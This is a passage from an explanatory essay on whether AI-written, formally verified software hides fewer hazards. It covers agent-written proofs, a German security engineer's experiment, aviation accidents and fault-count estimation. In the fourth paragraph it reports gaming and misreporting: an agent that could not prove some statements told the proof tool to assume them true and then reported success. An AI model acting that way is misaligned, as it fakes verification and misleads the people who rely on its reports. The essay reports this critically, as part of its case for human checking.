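A formal proof covers every possible input to a program, whereas testing covers only a sample. If a computer-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the proof's assumptions hold, then no rare trigger condition can make the program violate that specification. Such proofs could reduce u and h far more than reviewers could.

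Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software because specialists had to write them by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a general-purpose coding agent that writes complete proofs by itself. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), a team of agents worked on verifying xv6, a small operating system. The work runs to 1.6 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, but nobody has to read most of them as long as Rocq accepts them and they prove the intended theorem.

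Philipp, who works for a German security company, had AI agents write and verify about 78,000 lines of security software, nearly all of it without human coding. The proof tool accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check. For one encryption method, supervising the agents took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. This reduced human time by a factor of roughly 40, or 20 counting review and preparing instructions, though this is a single comparison.

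The software still contained faults. One routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which was correct only for the smallest version of the encryption method. In another program, the agent swapped two items in the procedure for making a secret key. Every proof passed, and the program completed its opening exchange with another computer. The first encrypted message failed because the other computer was running independently written software that followed the standard.

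In both cases the tool had proved that the code would not crash or overflow, but nobody had used it to prove that the result matched the standard. A stronger specification could have exposed the faults, but the agents also wrote most of the specifications, and a person had to check those against the standard. Philipp also found that an agent, unable to prove some statements, had told the tool to assume they were true and reported success.

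The earlier accidents show how much depends on the specification. A proof that MCAS met its requirements would probably have succeeded and changed nothing.

Qantas 72 is the best case for this method. Airbus had already listed an uncontrollable dive as a hazard. If its engineers had tried to prove that one faulty unit could never cause such a dive, whatever readings it sent, the proof would have failed because two spikes from one unit could cause it. But if they had assumed in the proof, as they believed, that one unit would not send repeated spikes, the proof would have succeeded and the flaw would have remained.

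Agents also can't yet verify everything. *Vero* (2026) tested whether they can build whole verified programs. The agents struggled with the harder tasks, where their changes to one part broke proofs or caused errors elsewhere.

### The terms without data

No one has measured any of the four terms for either AI-designed or human-designed systems. Researchers can count lines or functions, but they have no agreed way to count features, so even N is a guess. They can use scanner warnings to estimate h, but warnings are a poor substitute for hazards. The comprehension studies suggest how u might change, but only for a few lines of Java. Counting the hazards people have caught cannot give m, because the total number of hazards is unknown.

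Engineers can sometimes estimate what they have missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one tester finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second tester found half of what the first one found, so she probably found about half of everything:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

If two testers together find 50 faults in a program, and the overlap between their lists suggests a total of 60, about 10 remain unknown. This estimate fails if the testers think alike, because another 40 faults that neither could recognise would change neither their lists nor the estimate. Two AI models checking an AI's design might have this problem, so at least one of the searches should use people or a quite different method.

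The total number of hidden hazards will probably rise, at least for the next few years, because AI makes it easy to add features and nobody has shown close to a tenfold fall in the other three terms. It is harder to predict whether a single system will hide more hazards. A small component with a complete specification, such as an encryption routine that must match a published standard, may well be safer if AI writes it and proves it correct. AI is much less likely to make a system like MCAS safer, because the engineers' mistake there was in deciding what the system should do.
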